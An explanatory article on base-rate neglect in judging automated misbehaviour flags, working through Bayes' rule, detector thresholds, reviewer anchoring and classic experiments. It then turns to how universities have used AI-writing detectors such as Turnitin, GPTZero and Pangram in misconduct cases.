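# Base-rate neglect when humans act on automated misbehaviour flags

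## What an automated flag tells a reviewer

Base-rate neglect means judging a case by its own evidence while giving too little weight to how common the suspected thing is in general. Psychologists have studied it since the early 1970s, mostly with written puzzles about professions, taxis and medical tests. People face the same kind of judgement when they decide how to act on a flag, an automated signal that a case may involve misbehaviour. For example, universities run essays through detectors of AI-written text, benefit agencies score claims for fraud, banks monitor payments for money laundering, and AI companies monitor their own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves, such as editing code or sending messages) for unsafe actions.

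How far a reviewer should believe a flag depends on the software's accuracy, how many of the screened cases involve real misbehaviour, how suspicious a case has to look before the software flags it, and what the reviewer can find out independently. Most people get this calculation wrong, even though it is short.

Below, "guilty" means only that the misbehaviour is really present, and "innocent" means that it is absent. An AI agent can be guilty in this sense without intending anything.

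### The basic quantities

Suppose a system screens 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 are guilty. The base rate, which medical writers call prevalence, is the share of screened cases that are guilty, here 1%. The system flags 900 of the 1,000 guilty cases, so its sensitivity, the share of guilty cases it flags, is 90%. It also flags 990 of the 99,000 innocent cases, a false-positive rate of 1%.

The reviewer receives 1,890 flags, 900 correct and 990 wrong, without seeing these groups separately. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 900 out of 1,890, or about 48%.

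The term "false-positive rate" causes much of the confusion here. It means the share of innocent cases that are flagged, but it is easily misread as the share of flags that are wrong. In this example, the system flags 1% of the 99,000 innocent cases, and the reviewer never sees the rest. Those 990 false flags make up 52% of the 1,890 flags.

Counting the pile in this way is already Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

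precision = true flags / (true flags + false flags)

The same rule has a second form, which is quicker once one is used to it. It works in odds, the ratio of guilty to innocent cases. A base rate of 1% means prior odds of 1 to 99. After a flag:

posterior odds = prior odds × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more often the signal appears in guilty cases than in innocent ones. For this detector it is 90% divided by 1%, so a flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 90, which is strong evidence by most standards. Odds of 1 to 99 become 90 to 99, which is the same 48%.

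If the detector performs equally well in every population, the factor of 90 stays fixed and only the prior odds change. The table shows results for the same detector on 100,000 cases at three base rates.

| Base rate | Guilty cases flagged | Innocent cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18,000 | 800 | about 96% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | about 48% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | about 0.9% |

If a reviewer believes every flag, they will be wrong roughly one time in 23 in the top row and more than 99 times in 100 in the bottom row, even though the software and its setting are the same.

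This detector produces equal numbers of true and false flags at a base rate of about 1.1%, and below that most flags are false. When misbehaviour is rare, improving sensitivity does little to raise precision. At a 1% base rate, raising sensitivity to 100% would lift precision only from 48% to 50%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would lift it to about 65%.

This calculation requires a base rate, which is often unknown. If the true figure is between 0.5% and 5%, the precision of this detector is between 31% and 83%. The reviewer also has to choose which group's base rate to use, and that choice changes the estimated probability that a flag is correct. In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?* (1996), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer recalls facing this problem on his way to an HIV test required by the American immigration authorities. He belonged to several groups with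 different infection rates, and the formula did not specify which one to use. Likewise, a flagged student belongs to a university, a course and a year group, and a flagged payment belongs to a country and an industry.

### Where the threshold sits

Most detectors compute a score rather than a yes or no, and somebody chooses the threshold above which the system raises a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more guilty cases but also flags more innocent ones, and raising it does the opposite, so reducing both missed cases and false flags requires a better detector.

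Suppose the detector above could also run at a stricter and a looser setting, with the error rates below. These rates are invented but follow a plausible pattern. The base rate is 1%, and there are 100,000 cases.

| Setting | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Guilty cases missed | Innocent cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | 400 | 99 | 86% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 100 | 990 | 48% |
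| Loose | 98% | 5% | 20 | 4,950 | 17% |

Going from the middle to the loose setting catches 80 more guilty cases and flags 3,960 more innocent ones, about 50 for each extra catch. Only 2% of the added flags are correct. This isn't visible in the 17% in the last column, which averages the added flags with the more accurate ones from the middle setting.

The likelihood ratio of 90 is an average over all flags at the middle setting. It should be lower for a case that barely crossed the threshold and higher for one with an extreme score, but a reviewer who sees only the word "flagged" cannot tell these cases apart.

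Which setting is best depends on what the two errors cost. Write C_FP for the cost of acting against an innocent case, C_FN for the cost of letting a guilty one go, and p for the probability that this particular case is guilty. Correct decisions count as costing nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, since it does harm only if the case is innocent. Leaving the case alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

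p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

and rearranging gives the rule: act when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If punishing an innocent person is nine times as bad as missing a guilty one, the threshold for punishment is a 90% probability of guilt. A flag from the example detector is above that threshold at a base rate of 20% (precision 96%) and far below it at 1% (precision 48%). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1%. This might be true of a dangerous action by an AI agent that a short pause could stop. The 48% flag is then well above the threshold, and even the 0.9% flag from the population with one guilty case in 10,000 is only just below it.

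By the same rule, moving to the loose setting is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 50 times as bad as a false alarm, because the move adds about 50 false alarms for each miss it prevents.

The harm done by acting on a false flag depends on the action, not on the detector. Showing earlier drafts of an essay takes an innocent student an hour or so, while expulsion does vastly more harm. The same flag can therefore justify asking for drafts but fall far short of justifying expulsion, so nobody can sensibly answer whether to trust the detector until someone specifies what action would follow.

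### The reviewer as a second test

Organisations that act on flags usually respond to the base-rate problem by saying that a person checks the flags. That can be a good answer. The reviewer is in effect a second test, run only on the cases the first one flagged, and the same formula applies. The check's value depends on how often the reviewer confirms true flags compared with false ones.

Take the 1,890 flags from the 1% population, 900 true and 990 false, and give them to three imaginary reviewers.

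The independent reviewer looks at evidence that the software did not use, and confirms 80% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones. The anchored reviewer starts from the software's verdict, which biases their own judgement towards it. They look for reasons to doubt the verdict, mostly find none, and confirm 95% of the true flags and 70% of the false ones. The dismissive reviewer has seen many false alarms, expects another, and confirms only 40% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones.

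| Reviewer | Guilty cases confirmed | Innocent cases confirmed | Precision after review | Share of all misbehaviour caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 720 | 99 | about 88% | 72% |
| Anchored | 855 | 693 | about 55% | 86% |
| Dismissive | 360 | 20 | about 95% | 36% |

A confirmation from the anchored reviewer adds very little, because its likelihood ratio is 95/70, or 1.4, against 8 for the independent reviewer. Rubber-stamping, which means confirming the machine's verdict without any independent check, has a ratio of exactly 1 and leaves precision at 48%. On paper, a human makes the final decision in all of these systems. Experiments have measured how much a machine's verdict sways people, and the size of that effect determines which row describes a real office.

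The dismissive reviewer has excellent precision, but the system as a whole catches 36% of the misbehaviour. The software missed 100 of the 1,000 guilty cases, and the reviewer dismissed another 540. More than a third of the flags the reviewer dismissed were correct.

Which of the three reviewers is best depends on how bad a false accusation is compared with a miss. The dismissive reviewer clears 79 more innocent cases than the independent one but also misses 360 more guilty ones, which is better only if a false accusation is at least four and a half times as bad as a miss. The anchored reviewer catches 135 more guilty cases than the independent one but also wrongly accuses 594 more innocent ones, which is better only if a miss is at least 4.4 times as bad as a false accusation. Institutions do weigh the two errors that unequally, some in one direction and some in the other, so the independent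 reviewer is not always the best choice.

The reviewer's check is independent only if it relies on different clues from the detector's. Suppose the detector flags an essay for its flat, regular prose, and the reviewer then suspects it for the same reason. The 10% figure for false flags would not hold, because the innocent essays in the pile are the ones that have such prose.

### The classic experiments

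Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, tested whether people make this kind of inference correctly without help. They gave every subject the same five short personality sketches, said that psychologists had written them about a group of engineers and lawyers, and asked for the probability that each man was an engineer. They told 85 subjects that the group contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that it contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers.

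The comparison works however informative a sketch is, because the sketch's likelihood ratio is the same for both groups of subjects and cancels out. For any sketch, the odds given for an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the engineer-heavy group as in the lawyer-heavy group (70/30 divided by 30/70). Someone who would say 50% in the lawyer-heavy group should therefore say about 84% in the engineer-heavy one. The mean estimates were 50% in the lawyer-heavy group and 55% in the engineer-heavy group.

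One sketch described a man called Dick as able, motivated and popular with colleagues, but included nothing relevant to his profession, so the right answers were still 30% in one group and 70% in the other. The median answer was 50% in both groups. When subjects were asked about a man with no description at all, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. A reviewer who sees a flag from a detector that is barely better than chance should likewise stay close to the base rate, but the response to Dick's description gives reason to doubt that they will.

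In another experiment in the same paper, Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to predict what various people were studying from brief character sketches. They told some participants that such predictions are right 55% of the time, and told others 27%. The group given the lower figure was less confident, with a mean of 56% against 70%, but its predictions were no closer to the base rates of the different fields. If that carries over to flags, a notice saying that the detector makes mistakes would make reviewers less confident in their verdicts without changing them.

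The cab problem avoids the stereotypes that personality sketches, unlike flags, might invite. In the version in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977), 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab causes a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness identifies it as Green. When the court tests the witness in similar light, the witness names each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Green?

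The prior odds that the cab was Green are 15 to 85, and the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 12 to 17, a probability of 41%, so the cab was probably Blue even though a fairly reliable witness said Green. Out of 100 cabs, this witness would call 29 Green and be right about 12 of them and wrong about 17.

The median answer among Bar-Hillel's subjects was 80%, the witness's accuracy. More than a third gave exactly that figure, and only about 10% gave an answer close to 41%. When she and other researchers changed the order of the information, the colours, the base rate and the witness's accuracy, the typical answer still matched that accuracy.

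Bar-Hillel argues that people leave the base rate out because they think it has no bearing on the case, and there is decent evidence for this. When Lyon and Slovic offered subjects reasoned arguments for using the witness, the base rate, or both, half chose the argument for using the witness alone. People do use a base rate when it looks like a cause. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) examined a version of the problem in which the two companies are the same size but one of them has 85% of the accidents. The numbers are unchanged, but answers come closer to Bayes' rule, presumably because reckless drivers seem more relevant to this accident than the number of cabs a company owns. "Most students do not cheat" seems as remote from the individual case as the number of cabs.

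Expertise offers less protection than one would hope. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease? Out of 1,000 people, 1 is ill and about 50 of the healthy ones test positive, so the answer is about 2%. NEJM CardioExchange, a blog of the New England Journal of Medicine, retells the results in *"Numbers Traps" in Clinical Practice* (2011): 11 of the 60 got it right, and 27 answered 95%. (The question is slightly unfair. It leaves out the test's sensitivity, and the 2% assumes that the test catches every ill person.)

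*Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people who follow an AI system's advice uncritically are often committing base-rate neglect. They may start by treating guilt and innocence as equally likely, or they may confuse the probability of a flag given guilt with the probability of guilt given a flag. For the example detector at a 1% base rate, the first error gives a 99% probability of guilt, and the second gives 90%, the detector's sensitivity. The correct probability is 48%. The paper reports no experiment, but the second error is well documented. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* (2023) cites earlier work in which clinicians often gave the sensitivity when asked what a positive result meant, and were right about 10% of the time.

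Some people do use a base rate, but the wrong one. In a Turkish survey of 414 family physicians, *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024), the median estimate for breast cancer before any test was 10%, while the evidence supported 0.2%. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021) likewise attributes most of its practitioners' errors to starting estimates that were too high. A doctor who starts at 10% will put far too much trust in a positive test, even if they apply Bayes' rule correctly. Teaching that doctor the formula won't help, because they need the correct base rate. A fraud investigator who sees suspected fraud all day could easily overestimate the base rate in the same way.

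### Percentages and counts

Gigerenzer thought that the experiments had made people look worse at this kind of reasoning than they are by presenting everything in percentages. His own HIV test is an example. About 0.02% of German men had the virus, and the test caught 99% of infections and had a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Few people can combine those percentages in their heads, but they are easier to combine as counts. Among 10,000 men, two would have the virus, and both would most likely test positive. About 50 of the other 9,998 would also test positive. Only 2 of the 52 positives would be real, so a man who tested positive would have about a 4% chance of having the virus.

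These are natural frequencies, counts that keep each subgroup nested inside the whole population, as in the example of 100,000 cases above. They make the problem easier because they already include the base rate. The count of two real positives out of 10,000 men reflects how rare the virus is, so nobody has to multiply by the base rate afterwards. In a 1995 study by Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, people got 16% of answers right when the problems used percentages and 46% when they used natural frequencies.

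Later research found an effect in the same direction, but smaller. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs pooled 35 papers with 9,611 participants. They estimated that, without extra help, 4% of people reach the right answer from percentages and 24% from natural frequencies, so about three in four still fail with the better format. Adding a diagram raised either figure by a little over 20 percentage points. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) attribute part of this failure to a habit from school of converting the counts back into percentages before calculating.

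Larger reported gains need careful interpretation. When Cosmides and Tooby reworded the Harvard question in terms of people per thousand, the share of correct answers from Stanford undergraduates rose from 12% to 76% (from 3 to 19 out of 25). But the new wording also gave the test's sensitivity, which the original question had omitted. A student could also get the correct answer of 2% without understanding the problem, by dividing the 1 ill person by the 50 false positives.

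A flagging system can make a small, easy change by telling reviewers how many past flags were correct, as in "Of the last 1,890 cases flagged here, 900 turned out to be real." The reviewer then doesn't have to calculate how likely a flag is to be right. "99% specific" (specificity is 100% minus the false-positive rate) still requires that whole calculation, which the reviewer probably won't do.

### How general is the neglect?

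In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (1996), Koehler argued that psychologists had overstated the fallacy, and that the literature shows people almost always use base rates to some degree. They give base rates more weight when they have learned them from experience, when the problem is stated in frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the evidence about the individual.

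The engineer–lawyer data are compatible with this. The gap between 50% and 55% was small but statistically significant, so subjects did not ignore the base rate altogether. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, revisited the problem and asked whether subjects believed the sketches were drawn at random from the group. When subjects drew the sketches at random themselves, their answers moved toward Bayes' rule. "Underweighting" describes the evidence better than "neglect", though "neglect" is still the usual term.

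Koehler also objected to how people's answers were graded. Marking them wrong by Bayes' rule makes sense only if the assumptions behind the calculation hold and the researcher knows what people are trying to achieve. The cab problem assumes that the witness is 80% accurate whatever the mix of cabs on the street, but a real witness who knew that most cabs are Blue might need a much clearer view before saying Green. Similarly, a flag's false-positive rate that a vendor measured on one set of essays may not hold for another. And a reviewer who acts on a flag with a 48% chance of being correct may understand the odds but care a great deal about missing real misbehaviour.

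Koehler seems to be right about the psychology, but his findings offer limited reassurance about flag review. The favourable condition he names is learning the base rate from experience, which requires finding out which flags were true. A bank analyst who passes a case on and never hears of it again can't learn the base rate this way, and neither can a lecturer whose accused student accepts a penalty just to end the matter. They learn how often flags arrive, which is different from the base rate.

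### Two opposite errors

The classic experiments document the error of believing a flag too much. A reviewer may also make the opposite error, expecting innocence so firmly that even a strong flag has no effect on their judgement. Bayes' rule combines the prior odds with the likelihood ratio, and a person can give too little weight to either. Researchers before Kahneman and Tversky worried mainly about people underweighting the likelihood ratio. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards and his colleagues found that people were too conservative, revising their opinions in the right direction but not far enough.

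People can easily mistake this second error for good statistical sense. In the population with 1 guilty case in 10,000, a single flag leaves the probability of guilt at 0.9%, so a reviewer who dismisses single flags is nearly always right. If a second detector, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, flags the same case, the odds of guilt rise by another factor of 90 and the probability reaches about 45%. A reviewer who dismisses this case too, on the ground that flags are always false alarms, has counted the rarity of guilt twice. Long runs of false or trivial flags also make reviewers less attentive, which is known as alert fatigue. Researchers studying airport screening have asked whether people miss more targets simply because targets are rare.

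The two errors call for different tests. Kahneman and Tversky's design applies directly to the first. Two groups of reviewers get the same flagged file, but one group is told that 20% of screened cases are guilty and the other that 1% are. The odds they assign should differ by a factor of about 25, and if they hardly differ, the reviewers are neglecting the base rate. A test for the opposite error keeps the base rate fixed and varies the strength of the flag. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 90 should lead reviewers to odds ten times as high as a flag with a ratio of 9. Reviewers who assign similar odds in both cases are ignoring how strong the evidence is.

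The figure that offices most often have, the share of flags that reviewers confirm, cannot separate the errors. The independent reviewer from the earlier example confirms 43% of flags when the base rate is 1% and, with no change in skill, 77% when it is 20%. The anchored reviewer confirms 82% at the 1% base rate. An auditor who knows only that a reviewer confirms about four flags in five cannot tell whether the reviewer is checking carefully where misbehaviour is common or agreeing with the machine where it is rare.

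## AI-writing detectors and university misconduct cases

In April 2023, Turnitin added a detector of AI-written text to its plagiarism checker, which many universities already used. Instructors who open a student's paper now see the detector's percentage beside it, and have to decide whether to ignore the number, talk to the student or report an offence.

### How a detector scores an essay

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a probable next word, so its prose tends to be more predictable than a person's. Some detectors measure that predictability directly. Others, including Turnitin's, are neural networks that learn the patterns that separate human from AI writing by training on large collections of both. Turnitin acknowledges in its current guide to the detector that it cannot always explain an individual prediction.

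The software first discards everything that is not ordinary prose, such as lists, tables and references. It does not process English papers with fewer than 300 words left. It then gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account. It counts sentences above a threshold as AI-written and shows the instructor the percentage of sentences in that group.

A Turnitin score of 60% means the software classed 60% of the sentences as AI-written. It is not the probability that the student cheated, which also depends on the base rate and the rules of the course. The score is also an inexact measure of the amount of AI text, and Turnitin warns that a paper shown as 50% AI could contain as much as 65%. In a paper of only a few hundred words, the score tends to be either 0% or 100%, so a mix of human and AI writing can be scored as 100% AI.

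A second threshold determines which scores the instructor sees. Seven weeks after the launch, Turnitin (2023) reported that results in real use differed from those in its laboratory tests. The company ran 800,000 papers from before ChatGPT through the detector and found that false positives were more common among papers with scores below 20%. It considered hiding those scores, but teachers disliked the idea, so it marked them with an asterisk as less reliable. It has since hidden them, and a paper that scores between 1% and 19% now shows only the asterisk. This protects honest students when the detector wrongly flags a few of their sentences, but it also leaves the instructor without a usable score for a paper that is one-eighth AI-written.

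Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, show how much the choice of reporting threshold matters. They ran two detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on the essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Three of the six admissions cycles came before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT, so the researchers treated every flag in those cycles as false. Both detectors sort texts into "AI", "human" and "mixed", and GPTZero also gives a confidence level. The ranges in the table cover the three early cycles.

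| What counts as a flag | Early essays flagged | Early applicants with at least one flag | 2025 essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% | 29.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% | 53.7% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% | 23.2% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% | 34.5% |

GPTZero's false-positive rate is at least five times higher when "mixed" and less confident verdicts are counted. People who quote a false-positive rate for one of these products need to say which verdicts they counted.

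### How often detectors are wrong

Turnitin puts its false-positive rate below 1% for papers that score above 20%, and says it checks this on 700,000 papers from before ChatGPT whenever it updates the model. It has also published a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%, which its chief product officer explains is the chance that a highlighted sentence is human-written (Chechitelli, *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*). This is the share of flags that are wrong, not a false-positive rate, so the precision for sentences is about 96%. Most of the wrongly flagged sentences are close to real AI text, and 54% are right beside it. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* and Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* both repeated the 4% as a false-positive rate, following Turnitin's own label.

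Bloomberg also reported that Turnitin declined to make its service available for testing. The best independent tests cover its competitors, so they show what detectors can achieve but don't confirm Turnitin's own rate.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020 and on matching passages from four AI models. The three commercial products (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) each wrongly flagged at most 1% of the human-written medium and long texts and at most 2.4% of the short reviews. A free detector built to recognise GPT-2, a model from 2019, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human-written passages, depending on the genre. The test conditions favoured all four detectors, because the researchers chose each detector's threshold to fit the test passages, and none of the passages was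 a student essay.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first set a policy cap, the highest false-positive rate it will accept. It would then set each detector's threshold to stay within the cap and compare how much AI text each one still catches. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram kept its ability to catch AI text.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested three detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, using the versions available in June 2026 at their default settings. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 passages by 99 established writers, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. All three caught nearly everything that AI models had written from a simple prompt. But when Epoch gave the models five samples of an author's work and asked them to imitate the style, the detectors missed between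 10% and 18% of the imitations, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports a similar result for scientific abstracts. Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts and missed between 26% and 45% of the AI-rewritten ones, depending on the field. Even in the field where it missed the most, AI-rewritten abstracts were more than 2,000 times as likely to be flagged as human-written ones. At the pessimistic end of the study's margin of error, the ratio is still about 500.

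The misses depended strongly on which AI model had done the rewriting, so a detector can lose sensitivity when students switch to a newer model. In October 2026, the newest models that Turnitin listed as detectable dated from March. Updates to the detector can also make scores inconsistent. The University of Bristol told staff in its *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) that a draft and a final version might score differently if Turnitin's detection model changed between the two submissions.

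Good commercial detectors rarely flag purely human prose and more often err by missing AI text. The argument in universities, however, has mostly been about human writing being wrongly flagged.

### Two universities' arithmetic

Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) contains a calculation that many later critics have copied. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. The university had other reasons for disabling the detector: Turnitin had switched it on with less than a day's notice and without explaining how it worked, researchers had reported bias against non-native writers, and any outside detector would raise questions about student privacy.

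Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detection software in February 2026. In a memo to instructors, vice provost Bill Davis multiplied 148,547 papers from the autumn of 2024 by the same 1% and got "almost 1,485" false flags in one semester (Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*). The teaching centre at Northern Illinois University did a similar calculation for all first-year students in the United States and got 223,500 false flags.

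Each of these figures is calculated as if every paper were human-written. That was nearly true of Vanderbilt's papers from 2022, but it can't have been true in 2024. If AI had written a fifth of Washington State's papers, the same false-positive rate would give about 1,190 false flags instead of 1,485.

More importantly, none of these counts is enough to work out how likely a flag is to be right. That also requires the number of correct flags. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1% checks 10,000 papers. If AI wrote 20% of them, the detector flags 1,700 of the 2,000 AI papers and 80 of the 8,000 human ones, so about 96% of its flags are right. If AI wrote only 2%, it flags 170 AI papers and 98 human ones, so about 63% are right.

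Nobody knows the true share for a given course, but there is a way round that. False flags cannot exceed 1% of all papers if the false-positive rate is 1%. Dividing that 1% by the share of papers that the detector flags gives an upper limit on the share of flags that are wrong:

share of flags that are wrong ≤ false-positive rate / share of papers flagged

In its first weeks, Turnitin's detector rated 9.6% of 38.5 million papers as more than 20% AI-written. If the company's error rate is right, at most about one in ten of those flags was wrong. AAP's *Anniversary and number of papers reviewed sheds new light on data*, a company press release from April 2024, put the share of flagged papers at about 11% of 200 million, which lowers the limit to one in eleven.

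Washington State could have done the same division for its own students, because Turnitin has let administrators see their institution's combined scores since February 2024. Davis reports only the estimated number of false flags. In the admissions data, GPTZero's strict setting flagged at most 0.3% of essays in the early years, and all its flags on 2020 essays were wrong. It flagged 29.4% of essays in 2025, so about 99% of those flags were probably right.

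AI writing seems to be common enough for most flags to be right. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, by Do, who runs an education technology company, cites a 2026 survey of British undergraduates in which 94% used generative AI for assessed work and 12% put its text straight into what they submitted, up from 3% in 2024. But even if AI use is common across a university, there can be a seminar in which hardly anyone uses it. If the detector flags only 2% of the papers there, up to half of those flags could be false.

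The universities' counts are useful for estimating how many honest students staff would have to confront each year. A university can reasonably decide that 750 such conversations are too many, even if thousands of other flags are correct, but that figure does not show that flags are usually wrong.

### Why mostly correct flags still do harm

A student who writes 40 honest papers over a degree, each with a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of at least one false flag. A university where 96% of flags are correct can therefore falsely flag about a third of its honest students before they graduate. The figure falls to about 4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and to below 1% at the 0.02% rate that Pangram achieved on abstracts.

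The calculation assumes that a false flag on one paper does not make another more likely for the same student. The admissions essays provide a rough check because each applicant wrote five. In 2020, GPTZero's loosest setting wrongly flagged 1.4% of essays. If errors were independent, 6.8% of applicants would have had at least one flag, and the actual share was 6.4%. For Pangram's looser setting in 2022, the predicted share was 13.2% and the actual share 11.9%. Errors clustered slightly on the same writers, but most false flags fell on different people. If errors clustered more strongly over a whole degree, fewer honest students would receive a false flag, but a few would receive several.

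Some groups may be at greater risk of false flags. The best-known evidence is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who ran 91 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, through seven detectors. As Do recounts, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays on average and did far better on essays by American schoolchildren. The cause appeared to be simple vocabulary, which makes a text predictable. A later account, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reports that false flags became less common when ChatGPT improved the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays and more common when it simplified the American essays.

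That result applies to detectors from early 2023, and later results vary by tool. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native authors from 2018 to 2022. False-positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. The four methods that relied on simple word statistics flagged nearly every manuscript, while four others had rates below 1%. After professional editing, one detector's false-positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% and another's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had submitted English test scores, more often than others.

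The evidence on autistic writers is thinner. Chambers and Kelley (2026, *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*) compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and from general forums. A detector flagged 1.9% of the first group and 1.5% of the second, and the gap remained after they controlled for length and several features of style. However, they used OpenAI's GPT-2 detector from 2019, and the forum someone posts in is only a rough guide to whether they are autistic. They also report Turnitin's claim that its own detector puts non-native writers at a significant disadvantage only on texts shorter than 300 words.

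A higher flag rate in one group does not by itself show that a detector is biased. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. The early essays, where every flag counts as false, showed no such gap, so international applicants were apparently using AI more.

A correct flag can also point to AI use that the course allows. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected 642 published abstracts and had an AI model either polish each one or write a new one from the article. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the untouched abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished older abstracts and 80% of the polished recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The prompt asked for better prose, so the polishing went beyond correcting grammar. Turnitin says that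 corrections from Grammarly, a writing assistant, mostly do not set off its detector, but that text from Grammarly's generative features probably will.

Suppose a hypothetical course bans AI-written essays but allows AI polishing, and that among 1,000 papers, AI wrote 100, polished 300 and had no part in 600. At the rates GPTZero showed on recent abstracts, it would flag 85 of the AI-written papers and about 146 of the polished ones. Assume it flags none of the other 600, as with the older abstracts. All 231 flagged papers would involve AI, but only 37% of them would break the course's rules.

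Karr and colleagues also found large differences between disciplines. Pangram flagged 2% of recent chemistry abstracts and 27% of recent theology ones. The researchers link this to long words and academic vocabulary, and advise universities to expect more flags outside the sciences. But Pangram flagged none of the 152 older abstracts from theology and political science, so it seems more likely that many recent authors had used AI.

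Determined cheats can also avoid detection. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written and AI-polished abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to get past detectors, both products flagged fewer than 4% of them. (In 2025 Jabarian and Imas found Pangram robust against a different humanizer, so detectors' performance against these programs could easily change again.) In the example with 20% AI-written papers, a sensitivity of 4% would cut the precision from 96% to 50%. The students still correctly flagged would be those who had not tried to hide their use of AI, including some who believed they were following the rules.

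### What staff did with the flags

Turnitin tells instructors not to use its percentage as the sole basis for action. Washington State University's rules already prohibited relying on it alone. Even so, Davis reports that 33% of the hearing board's AI cases between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because no other evidence supported the detector's output.

This figure is better evidence of how instructors handled flags than of how many flags were false, because the board would also have cleared a guilty student if the flag was the only evidence. In at least a third of the cases that reached the board, instructors had passed on the detector's result without adding any independent evidence, which is rubber-stamping or close to it. The figure leaves out instructors who looked into a flag, found nothing and dropped the matter, so it can't show how common this was among all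 flags.

The share of misconduct referrals that Australian Catholic University dismissed does not show how often its AI detector was wrong, because staff refer some cases for reasons other than a flag and drop some flags without referring them. ABC News, the Australian public broadcaster, reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 allegations of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called the figures substantially overstated. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that it immediately dismissed any case that rested on Turnitin's detector alone. It had stopped using the detector in March 2025.

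Individual disputes show more clearly how people reason from a flag. In *Newby v. Adelphi University*, which Mondaq's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* summarises, a professor in New York State ran an undergraduate's essay through Turnitin and got a score of 100%. After a misconduct hearing, the university recorded a violation and then rejected the student's appeal. The student sued, arguing that the decision was arbitrary and that the university had denied him a fair hearing. The court ruled on January 28, 2026, and according to press reports it sided with the student and told Adelphi to clear his record.

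A score of 100% means that every sentence the software evaluated was above the threshold, not that the text is certain to be AI-written. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) reports that the university's own testers saw human text score 100% more than once. A professor's review, a hearing and an appeal are checks on the software only if at least one of them brings in independent evidence.

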